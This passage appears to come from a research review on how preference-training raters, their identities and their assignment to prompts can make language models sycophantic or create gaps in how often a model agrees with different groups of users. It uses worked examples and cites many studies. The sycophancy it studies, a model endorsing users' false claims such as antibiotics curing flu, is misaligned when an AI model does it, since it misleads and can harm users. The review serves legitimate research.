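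The arithmetic is simplest with one agreeing and one correcting answer per prompt. If $S$ is the model's rate of agreement after training, then

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta B$$

Training adds $\beta B$ to the log-odds of agreement, so it adds $\beta(B_A - B_B)$ to the difference in log-odds between the groups. Raters who score every answer more generously don't affect this difference, because they raise the rewards for agreeing and disagreeing equally.

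Suppose the model starts at 30% agreement with both groups and $\beta = 2$. Raters of group A's prompts prefer the agreeing answer 65% of the time, which is odds of 1.86 to 1. Raters of group B's prompts prefer it 45% of the time, or 0.82 to 1. Training multiplies the model's starting odds, which are 0.43 to 1, by the raters' odds raised to the power $\beta$, so in this case by their square:

- For group A, $0.43 \times 1.86^2 \approx 1.48$, which is about 60% agreement.
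- For group B, $0.43 \times 0.82^2 \approx 0.29$, which is about 22% agreement.

A 20-point difference between the raters has become a gap of 37 points between the users, although the starting model treated them alike.

Now suppose the company spreads both groups of raters across all the prompts, and each rater prefers agreement equally often whoever the user is. With an even mix, raters prefer agreement 55% of the time on everyone's prompts, and the model agrees with each group of users about 39% of the time.

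| Share of prompts that go to the group's own raters | Raters prefer agreement (A / B) | Model agrees after training (A / B) | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% / 45% | 60% / 22% | 37 points |
| 75% | 60% / 50% | 49% / 30% | 19 points |
| 50% | 55% / 55% | 39% / 39% | none |

Mixing the raters closes the gap but does little to reduce overall sycophancy. Agreement still rises from 30% to 39%, compared with an average of 41% with separate raters. Lowering average agreement requires another remedy, such as the penalty on agreeing answers that Shapira and colleagues derive.

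The gap also depends on how far training goes. In the example with separate raters, where the two tilts have opposite signs, the gap is 18 points at $\beta = 1$ and 67 points at $\beta = 4$. If both groups' raters favour agreement, but to different degrees, the gap first grows and then shrinks as the model comes to agree with everyone. With raters who prefer agreement 65% and 55% of the time, the gap is 21 points at $\beta = 2$, 37 points at $\beta = 5$ and only 4 points at $\beta = 20$. A finished model with no gap may therefore be one that agrees with everyone.

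Some systems instead use the reward model to choose among several answers sampled from the chat model, returning the one with the highest score. This method, known as best-of-N, depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their rewards are. With four samples and the two possible answers above, the system would agree with group A 76% of the time and with group B less than 1% of the time. These rates would be the same if the raters preferred agreement 51% of the time for group A and 49% for group B. The effect would be weaker in real models, which produce many different answers with overlapping scores, but small differences between raters can still have large consequences.

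### Four conditions for a gap

If the starting model treats both groups alike, preference training produces an agreement gap only when four conditions hold. The first three come from the hypothesis. Raters must differ, from one another or from one prompt to the next, in how much they reward agreement. That difference must line up with user cues, and the reward model must be able to detect those cues. The theory adds that the starting model must have some probability of both agreeing and not agreeing.

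People differ in their taste for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic AI, and they tended to say that it understood them best. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. However, the participants in these studies were not paid raters following a company's instructions, and neither result shows that one social group likes agreement more than another.

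Such differences can correlate with user cues when people rate answers to their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of doctors, who ask more specialised questions than other people and may also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on such ratings may be unable to separate the effect of the question from that of the person.

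Researchers demonstrated the problem using a public Anthropic dataset and two simulated kinds of rater, one judging answers for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. When each kind judged only its own type of prompt, none of the three reward models they trained could predict how that kind of rater would judge the other type. Accuracy was just under 55%, barely better than guessing, even though the reward models were given each rater's aim. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the raters and prompts. Anyone investigating an agreement gap would face the same difficulty, because if only group A's raters ever judge group A's prompts, the ratings can't show whether other raters would have favoured agreement just as much.

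Even a difference that lines up perfectly with a cue has no effect if the reward model can't detect the cue. In the worked example with separate raters, such a reward model would learn that agreement wins 55% of the time overall, and the chat model would agree with both groups 39% of the time.

There is good evidence that reward models react to information about the user. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had three reward models score identical answers to 127 questions while changing only a description of the user's psychological state. Compared with giving no description, describing the user as distressed and vulnerable raised the scores from one model, ArmoRM, by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered those from another, Skywork, by 1.12. Much of this may be a reaction to the presence of any description, since Skywork's scores fell almost as much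 when the user was described as driven and assertive.

More importantly, Harry and colleagues scored only one answer to each question, so they could not measure tilt. A reward model that takes a point off every answer to a distressed user doesn't change the trained model, because the deduction cancels when answers to that user are compared. To measure tilt, researchers would need to score both an agreeing answer and a correcting answer under each user description and check whether the difference between the scores changes.

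Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven frontier models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories. A user then stated the opposite verdict, and the researchers compared the model's new answer with the one it gave when that statement was removed. Pooled over ten of the models, the statement's effect was about 40 points larger on stories where the model had been uncertain, with at least 4 of its 21 initial answers differing from the rest, than on stories where all 21 had agreed.

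Even on stories where Claude Sonnet 5's initial answers were unanimous, the user's statement made it change its verdict 17.5 points more often. Claude Opus 5's verdicts did not shift even on stories it was uncertain about. Huang and Zhang tested finished models, so their results don't directly test the effect of $p(1-p)$ during training. But they do show that testers should measure $p$ with the user's claim in the prompt, because a model that always answers the neutral question correctly may be much less certain once the user has disagreed with it.

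### Three routes from raters to a gap

Raters may judge prompts from people like themselves. This happens automatically when users rate answers to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues conjecture makes models more sycophantic. It can also happen when a company hires raters in a particular country to judge prompts from that country. If those raters consider a blunt correction rude and raters elsewhere don't, the model could learn to correct users less when they write like people from that country, even if no rater favours their own group.

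A single pool of raters could also create a gap by responding to the user's stated identity. A rater who sees that the flu message comes from a volunteer for their own party might not want that person corrected. Another might prefer a response that agrees with a user with little schooling, because correcting them feels condescending. Spreading the raters evenly over all prompts would not help here, because the same raters prefer agreement 65% of the time with one cue and 45% with the other. Hiding the user's profile from the raters would help, unless the user's dialect or choice of topic reveals the same information.

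In the remaining route, raters share the user's mistaken belief. They pick the answer that matches their own view, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. Suppose that raters who think antibiotics cure flu prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, while other raters prefer it 40% of the time. If five in eight of the raters who judge group A's prompts hold the belief, and one in eight of those who judge group B's prompts do, the agreeing answer wins 65% of the time for group A and 45% for group B, as in the worked example. Instructions not to reward flattery would make little difference to raters who hold the belief, because they think they are choosing the correct answer.

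Shared beliefs might even cause a gap when a single pool rates every response and ignores who the user is. Group A's users might mostly state mistakes that the raters share, while group B's users state mistakes that the raters recognise. The raters would then usually prefer agreement when cue A is present and reject it when cue B is present. If the reward model learns the cue as a shortcut, the chat model could accept the antibiotics plan more readily from group A, although the raters would have treated both users the same. This is speculative, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simulation makes it more plausible, since their reward models also struggled when two features of the ratings always occurred together.

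### How much preference training contributes

Most sycophancy may arise before anyone rates an answer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) at each stage of training. When the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

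This is strong evidence against ratings as the main source of sycophancy in these models, but much weaker evidence against them as a source of agreement gaps, because Yang and colleagues did not compare groups of users. In the worked example, suppose instead that raters preferred agreement 60% of the time for group A and 40% for group B. Training would raise the model's agreement from 30% to 49% with group A and lower it from 30% to 16% with group B. The average would rise by less than three points, so pooling the users would hide a gap of 33 points.

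A rise in sycophancy during preference training also doesn't prove that raters favoured agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy in a version of OLMo 3 emerged during DPO. OLMo 3 was also the only family in which Yang and colleagues found an increase at that stage on all three tests. Training on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers was important. But the paper attributes the increase to a teacher model, whose sycophancy carried over through data that looked neutral. Removing up to 60,000 training examples that seemed most responsible had little effect.

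Some agreement may also have nothing to do with approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models accept a user's false claim partly because of a more general and often useful tendency to revise answers in light of new information in the prompt. They took exam questions that four frontier models could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from a credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see their answer made little difference. If approval were the main reason for the agreement, the audience should have mattered more.

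That experiment suggests that agreement gaps can arise without biased raters. Its models followed a source more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy, so a cue that makes a user seem well informed could increase agreement by itself. *When Truth Is Overridden* found almost no effect of claimed expertise, but in much smaller models. Researchers can separate this explanation from the effect of ratings by measuring the gap before and after preference training, because ratings can't have caused a gap that was already there.

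## Choosing raters: what their identity changes and what it does not

Raters can cause an agreement gap only if they differ in how much they reward agreement. There is good evidence that people reward agreement, and that different groups rate the same answers differently. The hypothesis that a company's choice of raters affects how its model treats different users depends on one group rewarding agreement more than another, and there is much less evidence for that.

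### Whether people reward agreement

Evidence that raters favour agreement goes back to at least 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of whether Anthropic's crowdworkers chose it. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. People's tastes have probably changed less since then than the models, which are now obsolete.

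*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had blamed the narrator, such as announcing a pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had just miscarried. They then read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

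On a seven-point scale, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 0.46 points higher in the live chats, and 0.64 and 0.90 points higher in the two experiments with imagined dilemmas. They also trusted the sycophantic source more and were more willing to return to it. The results for imagined dilemmas matter because many raters judge answers to other people's questions. Apparently people can enjoy a reply that takes the user's side even when the dispute isn't their own, at least when asked to imagine themselves in the user's place.

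These experiments may exaggerate how much people prefer agreement. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between two. In the live chats, the chatbot that disagreed had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being agreed with. A rater reading answers about antibiotics would usually see a gentler correction. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

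Participants also didn't seem to notice the flattery. In written comments after the live chats, 7% of those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the other chatbot. Telling raters to mark down flattery may therefore achieve little, because they have to recognise it first.

### How identity changes ratings

To see whether a rater's identity matters, researchers need different people to rate the same answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,095 people in the US and Germany, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person scored five answers, picked at random from a set of 1,761, for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which made 27,375 ratings in total. All the prompts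 concerned gender. The answers came from a chat model without safety filtering, which was sometimes told to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person.

Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because any difference on the five-point scale counted as disagreement, and three people choosing at random would disagree 96% of the time. But part of the disagreement followed group lines, and it carried over to models that the researchers trained on each group's ratings:

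| Raters | How they rated the same answers | Models trained on their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | 18% less toxic | 3.5 points more toxic |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | 27% more emotionally aware | 4.9 points less emotionally aware |
| Black raters, compared with white raters | 44% more emotionally aware | 4.6 points less emotionally aware |

The percentages in the middle column come from a regression that holds the rater's other traits constant, and they most likely describe odds. If so, when a woman has a 50% chance of scoring an answer above a certain toxicity level, an otherwise similar man has about a 45% chance. The difference between Black and white raters would turn a 50% chance into 59%.

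Of the five qualities, helpfulness is closest to what raters judge in an ordinary preference comparison. Gender, politics and ethnicity did not significantly affect how helpful raters found the answers. Only age did, with raters aged 51 to 60 finding them 40.6% less helpful than the youngest raters did.

For the last column, Ali and colleagues trained seven open models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from each group, then had GPT-4o-mini score the trained models' answers. Training on stricter raters' ratings produced stricter models. Women, for example, judged more of the answers toxic, and models trained on their ratings were less toxic. The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret because they depend on how GPT-4o-mini scores it. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but conservative users might disagree with both.

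This is direct evidence that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the groups differ in how much they reward agreement, or even that they would choose different answers in a preference comparison. If men scored every answer one step less toxic than women did, both groups would still rank the answers identically. In this experiment, a difference in strictness alone could have affected the models, because the researchers built their training data from the five-point scores rather than from direct comparisons.

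The same data could support a better test. Some answers accept the user's hostile premise and others reject it. When asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", the model supplied reasons, but when asked why women are such a pain, it replied that they are a blessing. Researchers could label all 1,761 answers this way and check whether men are more lenient than women towards every answer or mainly towards those that accept the premise. Only the second result would show that men and women differ in how much they reward agreement.

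### What broader recruitment reveals

Two larger projects give a better picture of how much people's preferences vary. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) aimed for both depth within countries and breadth across them. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The UK and US samples, of at least 300 people each, roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies with quotas, so that regions with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. Even so, the pool was disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

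Before participants talked to any model, Kirk and colleagues asked them what they wanted from one. Most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were split on whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average score of 54 and a much wider spread. These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular answers, perhaps partly because of how the task was designed. A company therefore can't learn much from a recruitment survey about how much a rater likes being agreed with, and has to look at which answers the rater chooses.

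Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four answers, including a balanced one and two that leaned towards opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country, and each country had substantial numbers of people at every combination of the values the researchers measured.

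A grieving person may reasonably want religious or secular advice, and neither endorses a false claim, so choosing one doesn't show a preference for sycophancy. But the survey exposed a problem that also affects research on agreement. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values, so raters who would have preferred such an answer usually couldn't choose it. Asking the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

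Diverse raters can reveal a difference in taste only if the answers they compare differ in the relevant way. To measure a taste for agreement, the company needs mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't. A modern model might correct the antibiotics claim in all four samples, and then the ratings wouldn't show whether raters prefer agreement, however carefully the company had recruited them.

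Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. As noted earlier, its raters favoured agreement much less than Arena's users or Anthropic's crowdworkers did. The broader recruitment could explain the difference, but so could the more varied answers.

### Whether groups differ in rewarding agreement

The experiments on interpersonal dilemmas come closer to testing this than the rating datasets do, because the researchers controlled whether each participant got a sycophantic reply. They found no significant difference by age, gender, race, personality, experience of AI or attitudes towards it in how much sycophancy raised participants' ratings of quality or trust, or their willingness to return.

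This null result weakens the first condition of the hypothesis, that raters differ in how much they reward agreement. If men and women, or Black and white participants, had very different tastes for agreement, these experiments would probably have shown it. Participants did differ in how generously they rated replies overall. In the first experiment with imagined dilemmas, for example, men rated both kinds of reply about 0.3 points lower than women did. A difference like that cancels out when a rater compares two answers.

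However, the experiments could only have detected large differences between groups. In the live chats reported in the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, sycophancy raised men's willingness to return by 0.58 points less than women's, with a standard error of 0.27. The average effect was 0.61, so this would mean an effect of roughly 0.9 for women and 0.3 for men. Even this difference, which would have been statistically significant on its own, was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing 21 such differences. They were right to make the correction, since about one in twenty tests would pass by chance if there were no real differences.

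The live experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between men and women only if the difference was at least 2.8 standard errors, or 0.77 points, which is more than the average effect of sycophancy. With the correction for 21 tests, this threshold rises to about 1.1 points. So the experiment could reliably detect a case where women loved agreement and men disliked it, but not one where both liked it and women liked it twice as much. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points would have taken about 5,200 participants, even without the correction. Power was lower for race, because only 119 of the 800 participants were Black.

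The list of traits also left out politics and education, which matter for the user cues in the flu example. All the participants lived in the US, so the experiments couldn't show whether people's dislike of blunt correction varies by country.

Differences between raters that are too small for these experiments to detect could still have visible effects. Suppose group A's raters prefer agreement 57.5% of the time and group B's raters 52.5%, and each group judges only its own users' prompts. Starting from 30% agreement with $\beta = 2$, as in the earlier worked example, the model would end up agreeing with group A's users 44% of the time and group B's 34%, so a five-point difference between raters would become a gap of almost ten points between users. The null result is therefore a good reason to doubt large differences between groups of raters, but it can't rule out an agreement gap between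 users.

### Why demographic labels are weak proxies for taste

Members of the same group also disagree with each other a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured this for toxicity using Krippendorff's α:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the disagreement among raters who scored the same answer, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the disagreement we would expect if someone shuffled the scores among all the answers. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Within groups, α was 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for white raters, 0.38 for both men and women, 0.39 for liberals and 0.44 for Black raters. So even within the same group, raters disagreed 56% to 67% as much as they would by chance.

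If preferences for agreement vary the way toxicity ratings do, a company can predict little about what a person will reward from their demographic group. In a made-up example, group A's raters prefer agreement five percentage points more often than group B's on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. A randomly chosen member of A would then prefer agreement more often than a randomly chosen member of B only 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

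Replacing all of B's raters with A's would raise the pool's average preference for agreement by five points. Splitting either group in half by how much its raters like agreement would produce two pools 24 points apart. A company that wants to control its pool's preference for agreement should therefore measure each rater's preference with a set of mixed pairs before relying on demographics.

Demographics can still matter to the agreement gap even when a label is a poor guide to any one person, because training responds to the average preference of the people who judge each group's prompts. When thousands of people with that label do the rating, a small difference in averages remains however much individuals vary. The five-point difference in this example is the same one that produced the gap of almost ten points described above.

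### When developers choose raters who agree with them

Companies also select raters by their opinions, sometimes openly. When OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, it tested how often candidates agreed with its researchers and graded the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts.

Such a test can change a pool's make-up without mentioning identity. Suppose equal numbers of people from two groups apply, and 80% of one group passes but only 60% of the other. The first group will then make up 57% of the pool. A quota would restore the smaller group's numbers, but its views might still be underrepresented, because the members who passed are the ones who think most like the researchers.

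Screening could also reduce an agreement gap. If the test includes mixed pairs and the researchers mark the correcting answer as right, the people who pass will tend to be those who reject sycophancy, whatever their group. The remaining raters would then differ less in how much they reward agreement. But a test with questions only about offensive language might do nothing to reduce sycophancy.

Coyne argues that the right way to choose raters depends on what their judgements are for. If raters are meant to apply the researchers' standards to more cases than the researchers have time for, it makes sense to reject raters who disagree with the researchers. If they are meant to provide evidence about facts, they need relevant knowledge. If they are meant to reveal what a community thinks, or to decide on its behalf how a model should behave, they should be representative of it, and rejecting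 those who disagree with the researchers defeats the purpose. Checking how often raters agree with one another is also inappropriate in these cases, since a community may well be divided.

Coyne's main recommendation is to split the work and choose raters separately for each part. For the flu message, people with medical knowledge would judge whether an answer is correct, while a representative pool would judge whether it is clear and respectful. A rater who believes antibiotics cure flu could then no longer reward a false answer for matching that belief, but their opinion on whether the correction sounds condescending would still count.

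### When the same person rates differently the next time

All of this assumes that each rater has a preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect stable preferences. People often answer survey questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

Some people in PRISM rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In about 20% of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. This inconsistency isn't very worrying, since there is little to like or dislike in a greeting. Another person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

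Raters' scores can change without their choices changing. PRISM's raters moved a slider without seeing a number, and a person could rate two answers 20 points lower on a bad day but still prefer the same one. When raters choose at random, however, the data will understate how much they reward agreement. If people who normally prefer agreement 65% of the time choose randomly in a third of comparisons, the recorded rate falls to 60%. If two groups both chose randomly that often, a difference of 20 percentage points between them would shrink to about 13, which would also reduce the gap in agreement that training could produce.

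Effects were more systematic in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed 100 of its raters and found that removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Some of this may be an artefact of the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, the result shows that a company can shift a pool's average opinion with a quality check that looks neutral. The researchers acknowledge that whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better reward models is an open question.

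Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their consistency, so a company couldn't have used those traits to identify the inconsistent raters. This suggests that careless rating isn't concentrated in one group, which makes it slightly less likely that carelessness explains the agreement gap.

Less reassuringly, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between two prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently. One person gave a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls a score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. There were only three such pairs of prompts, so the exact figure means little. But dialects also differ in wording, and if wording can change a rating this much, a single pool of raters could unintentionally treat the same claim differently depending on the user's dialect.

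Raters can also be consistent and still understand the task differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. The second will reward agreement more often, even if both dislike flattery. Repeating questions can't detect this difference, because each rater will give the same answer every time. If groups interpret the word differently, clearer instructions would be a better remedy than new raters.

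### Quotas, numbers and records

Quotas should cover the traits the company suspects matter. A pool that matches the census on age, gender and ethnicity, as PRISM's US and UK samples roughly did, could still lean heavily towards one party or graduates. Aiming for balance may not be enough. Ali and colleagues wanted a balanced political spread, but only 208 of their 1,095 raters called themselves conservative or rather conservative.

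A representative pool can also be too small to study minorities. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a representative pool of 1,000 will include about 50 of its members. The company can recruit extra people from that group to measure their preferences accurately, then give each of them less weight when calculating the whole pool's average. Quotas should also cover combinations of traits, so that conservative raters, for example, aren't mostly older men. Otherwise an effect of age or gender could look like an effect of politics.

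How many raters each group needs depends on how much people vary and how many comparisons each person makes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two equally large groups, the number of raters per group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \left[\tau^2 + (0.25 - \tau^2)/m\right]}{d^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of mixed pairs each person judges and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of individual tastes within a group. The formula assumes that overall preferences are close to even. If $\tau$ is 15 points, as in the made-up example above, the numbers are as follows.

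| Mixed pairs per rater | Raters per group to detect a 5-point difference | Raters per group to detect a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 430 | 110 |
| 20 | 210 | 53 |
| 100 | 155 | 39 |

The number of people required falls by half if each person judges 20 pairs instead of five. Beyond 20, extra pairs help much less, because they only measure the same people more precisely. Detecting a five-point difference takes at least about 140 raters per group, however many pairs each rater judges. By the same formula, two groups the size of Ali and colleagues' sample of 138 Black raters, with each rater judging five mixed pairs, could reliably reveal only differences of about nine points or more.

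Finally, a company has to record enough to analyse the results later. At a minimum, it needs a code for each rater that links all of that person's judgements without revealing their name. Kirk and colleagues attached each code to a detailed profile, let people describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and allowed them to decline any demographic question. For studying agreement, the most useful addition would be the rater's own belief about the claim. A short quiz, separate from the rating work, could ask, for example, whether antibiotics cure flu. Analysts could then distinguish raters who reward agreement from raters who share the user's mistake.

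The record should also include the order of the answers and the version of the instructions the rater saw. Repeating and rewording a few items would show how stable each person's choices are, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small subset can be informative, which keeps the cost down. Companies should keep the same information, including test answers, about applicants they reject and raters they later remove. Without it, analysts can't tell whether screening removed one group more often than another, or whether it removed the people least willing to reward agreement.

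## Assigning prompts to raters, and learning from users' own feedback

A company can fill every quota and still build an agreement gap into its ratings, because training on each prompt depends on the raters who judged that prompt. In the earlier worked example, two groups of raters produced agreement rates of 60% and 22% when each judged only its own users' prompts. When the company spread the raters evenly across prompts, the rate was 39% for everyone. Pool-wide totals would not reveal the difference, because in both cases half the raters come from each group and raters prefer agreement in 55% of all comparisons.

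Few companies would divide the work like this on purpose, but ordinary practices can have the same effect. Only people who read Hindi can judge answers in Hindi, so users who write in Hindi depend on the tastes of whichever Hindi readers the company hired. A company that sends medical questions to nurses, or lets raters pick tasks from a queue, also matches certain prompts with certain people. Language is probably the hardest of these constraints to relax, but translation helps. For their five-country survey, Zhang and colleagues had professional translators put the same prompts and answers into each language. A company that translated false claims this way could see whether raters in Italy and India treat the same mistake differently.

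Companies can pair people with prompts in three main ways.

| Design | What the company gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters write prompts and rate the answers to them | Varied prompts, and raters who know what each question meant | People who hold a mistaken belief judge the answers that correct it |
| Independent raters judge other people's prompts | Control over who sees what, and several opinions on the same prompt | Raters misread the user, or react to who the user seems to be |
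| Users rate their own chats | Free ratings from people with real problems | Only some users bother to rate, and the model may know a lot about them |

### When the author is also the rater

In author-coupled rating, the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models, and the chat models trained on them, more sycophantic than independent rating does. Their argument rests on the self-agreement described earlier. Someone who writes that antibiotics will cure their flu probably believes it, and that belief also influences their choice between an answer that agrees with them and one that corrects them. An independent rater often won't share the belief.

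In the earlier example of self-agreement, raters who share the mistaken belief prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, other raters prefer it 40% of the time, and the belief is more common in group A. If every author believes what they write, and the starting model and $\beta$ are the same as before, the results are:

| Who rates the answers to a false claim | Raters prefer agreement (A / B) | Model agrees after training (A / B) |
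|---|---|---|
| The author of the claim | 80% / 80% | 87% / 87% |
| Someone else from the author's group | 65% / 45% | 60% / 22% |
| Anyone in an evenly mixed pool | 55% / 55% | 39% / 39% |

Author coupling produces by far the most sycophantic model here, but no agreement gap, because people who make the mistake are equally likely to defend it in both groups. The conjecture is about a model's overall sycophancy. Author coupling would create a gap only if the groups also differed in how they respond to correction. If group B's authors preferred agreement 60% of the time instead of 80%, the model would agree with them 49% of the time, compared with 87% for group A.

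There are reasons to doubt the conjecture. A person with flu has more to gain from a correction than a stranger does, and might rate it highly. Paid raters who have to come up with a prompt may also invent a patient, in which case they have no mistaken belief of their own to defend. If people who write prompts care most about the truth when a mistake would harm them, their preference for agreement should shrink as the stakes rise, but the evidence for this is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that among Anthropic's crowdworkers, the margin in favour of more agreeable answers fell from 12.5 points when little was at stake to 2.9 points when a lot was. Among Arena's users, the margin rose from 7.8 points to 16.3.

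Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. Shapira and colleagues scored answers with public reward models and did not compare the two kinds of rating. The differences between public datasets, described earlier, fit the conjecture but are weak evidence for it. Arena's users and Anthropic's crowdworkers talked to the models themselves, and they favoured agreement more than Community Alignment's raters, who also judged prompts that the researchers supplied.

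Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI grader label how open each user seemed to disagreement. On contested claims, Arena's users favoured the more agreeable answer by 18.8 points when their message sounded closed to disagreement, and by 6.0 points when it sounded ambivalent. These users were voting on answers to their own messages, so they may have favoured agreeable answers because they did not want correction. But an independent rater might also pick the more soothing answer to an angry message. Community Alignment showed the opposite pattern on contested claims, with margins of 6.2 points for closed messages and 11.6 for ambivalent ones. The labels for which answer was more agreeable are also noisy. When three AI graders scored the same pairs, any two gave the same verdict (one answer, the other, or a tie) only 54–61% of the time.

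Community Alignment could support a better test than any yet published. Its 3,603 raters judged both supplied prompts and their own, and the median rater made 67 comparisons, so researchers could check whether the same person favours agreement more on their own prompts. This would rule out stable differences in taste between people. Researchers would have to compare only the opening messages of conversations, because raters always wrote the later ones themselves, and match the claims, since a person's own prompts may contain different mistakes from the supplied ones. The older public datasets are less suitable. Anthropic's doesn't identify who made each rating, and both Anthropic's and PRISM have only one rater per prompt, so they can't show how anyone else would have judged it.

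A cleaner experiment would ask people to write messages about things they believe, then have three people judge the same pair of answers to each message: the author, another member of the author's group and a member of a different group. Comparing the author with the other group member would show the effect of author coupling, and comparing the two non-authors would show whether the groups judge the same answers differently. Assuming every choice is independent, researchers would need about 1,570 mixed pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, or 390 for a ten-point difference. To test the whole conjecture, they would also have to train a reward model on each set of ratings and compare the reward tilts.

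### What independent raters misread

Independent raters are less likely to share the user's mistake, but they have to guess what somebody else meant and wanted. People are not very good at this. In the 2024 paper *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, human annotators predicted how people with given profiles would respond in 300 cases and were often wrong. AI judges did about as well.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in their posts with the emotions outsiders saw in them. The outsiders could choose any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Their agreement with the writers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 (no better than chance) to 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. AI models did better than the human outsiders on most emotions.

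Outsiders can also disagree with one another about what a particular user would like. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), pairs of human judges picked the same answer 94% of the time for ordinary prompts, but only 40% for prompts tailored to a particular user. The sample was tiny and the second figure has a margin of error of 43 points, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The judges' feedback suggests that agreement fell because they had to read longer answers, keep track of more of the user's requirements, and take the perspective of someone whose preferences they might not share.

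How much this matters depends on what the rater is judging. A rater who mistakes a frightened user for a confident one can still tell that antibiotics don't work on flu. But the same mistake could easily change their opinion on how gently to correct the user, or on who was at fault in a family argument.

Misreading could cause an agreement gap even if no rater is biased. Suppose raters who understand a message prefer agreement 35% of the time, and raters who misunderstand it choose at random. If they misunderstand 40% of group A's messages, perhaps because of an unfamiliar dialect, and none of group B's, they will prefer agreement in 41% of comparisons for A and 35% for B. Starting from 30% agreement with $\beta = 2$, the model would then agree with group A 17% of the time and with group B 11%. Random choices weaken the pressure towards correction, so the model corrects users less when raters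 often misunderstand their messages.

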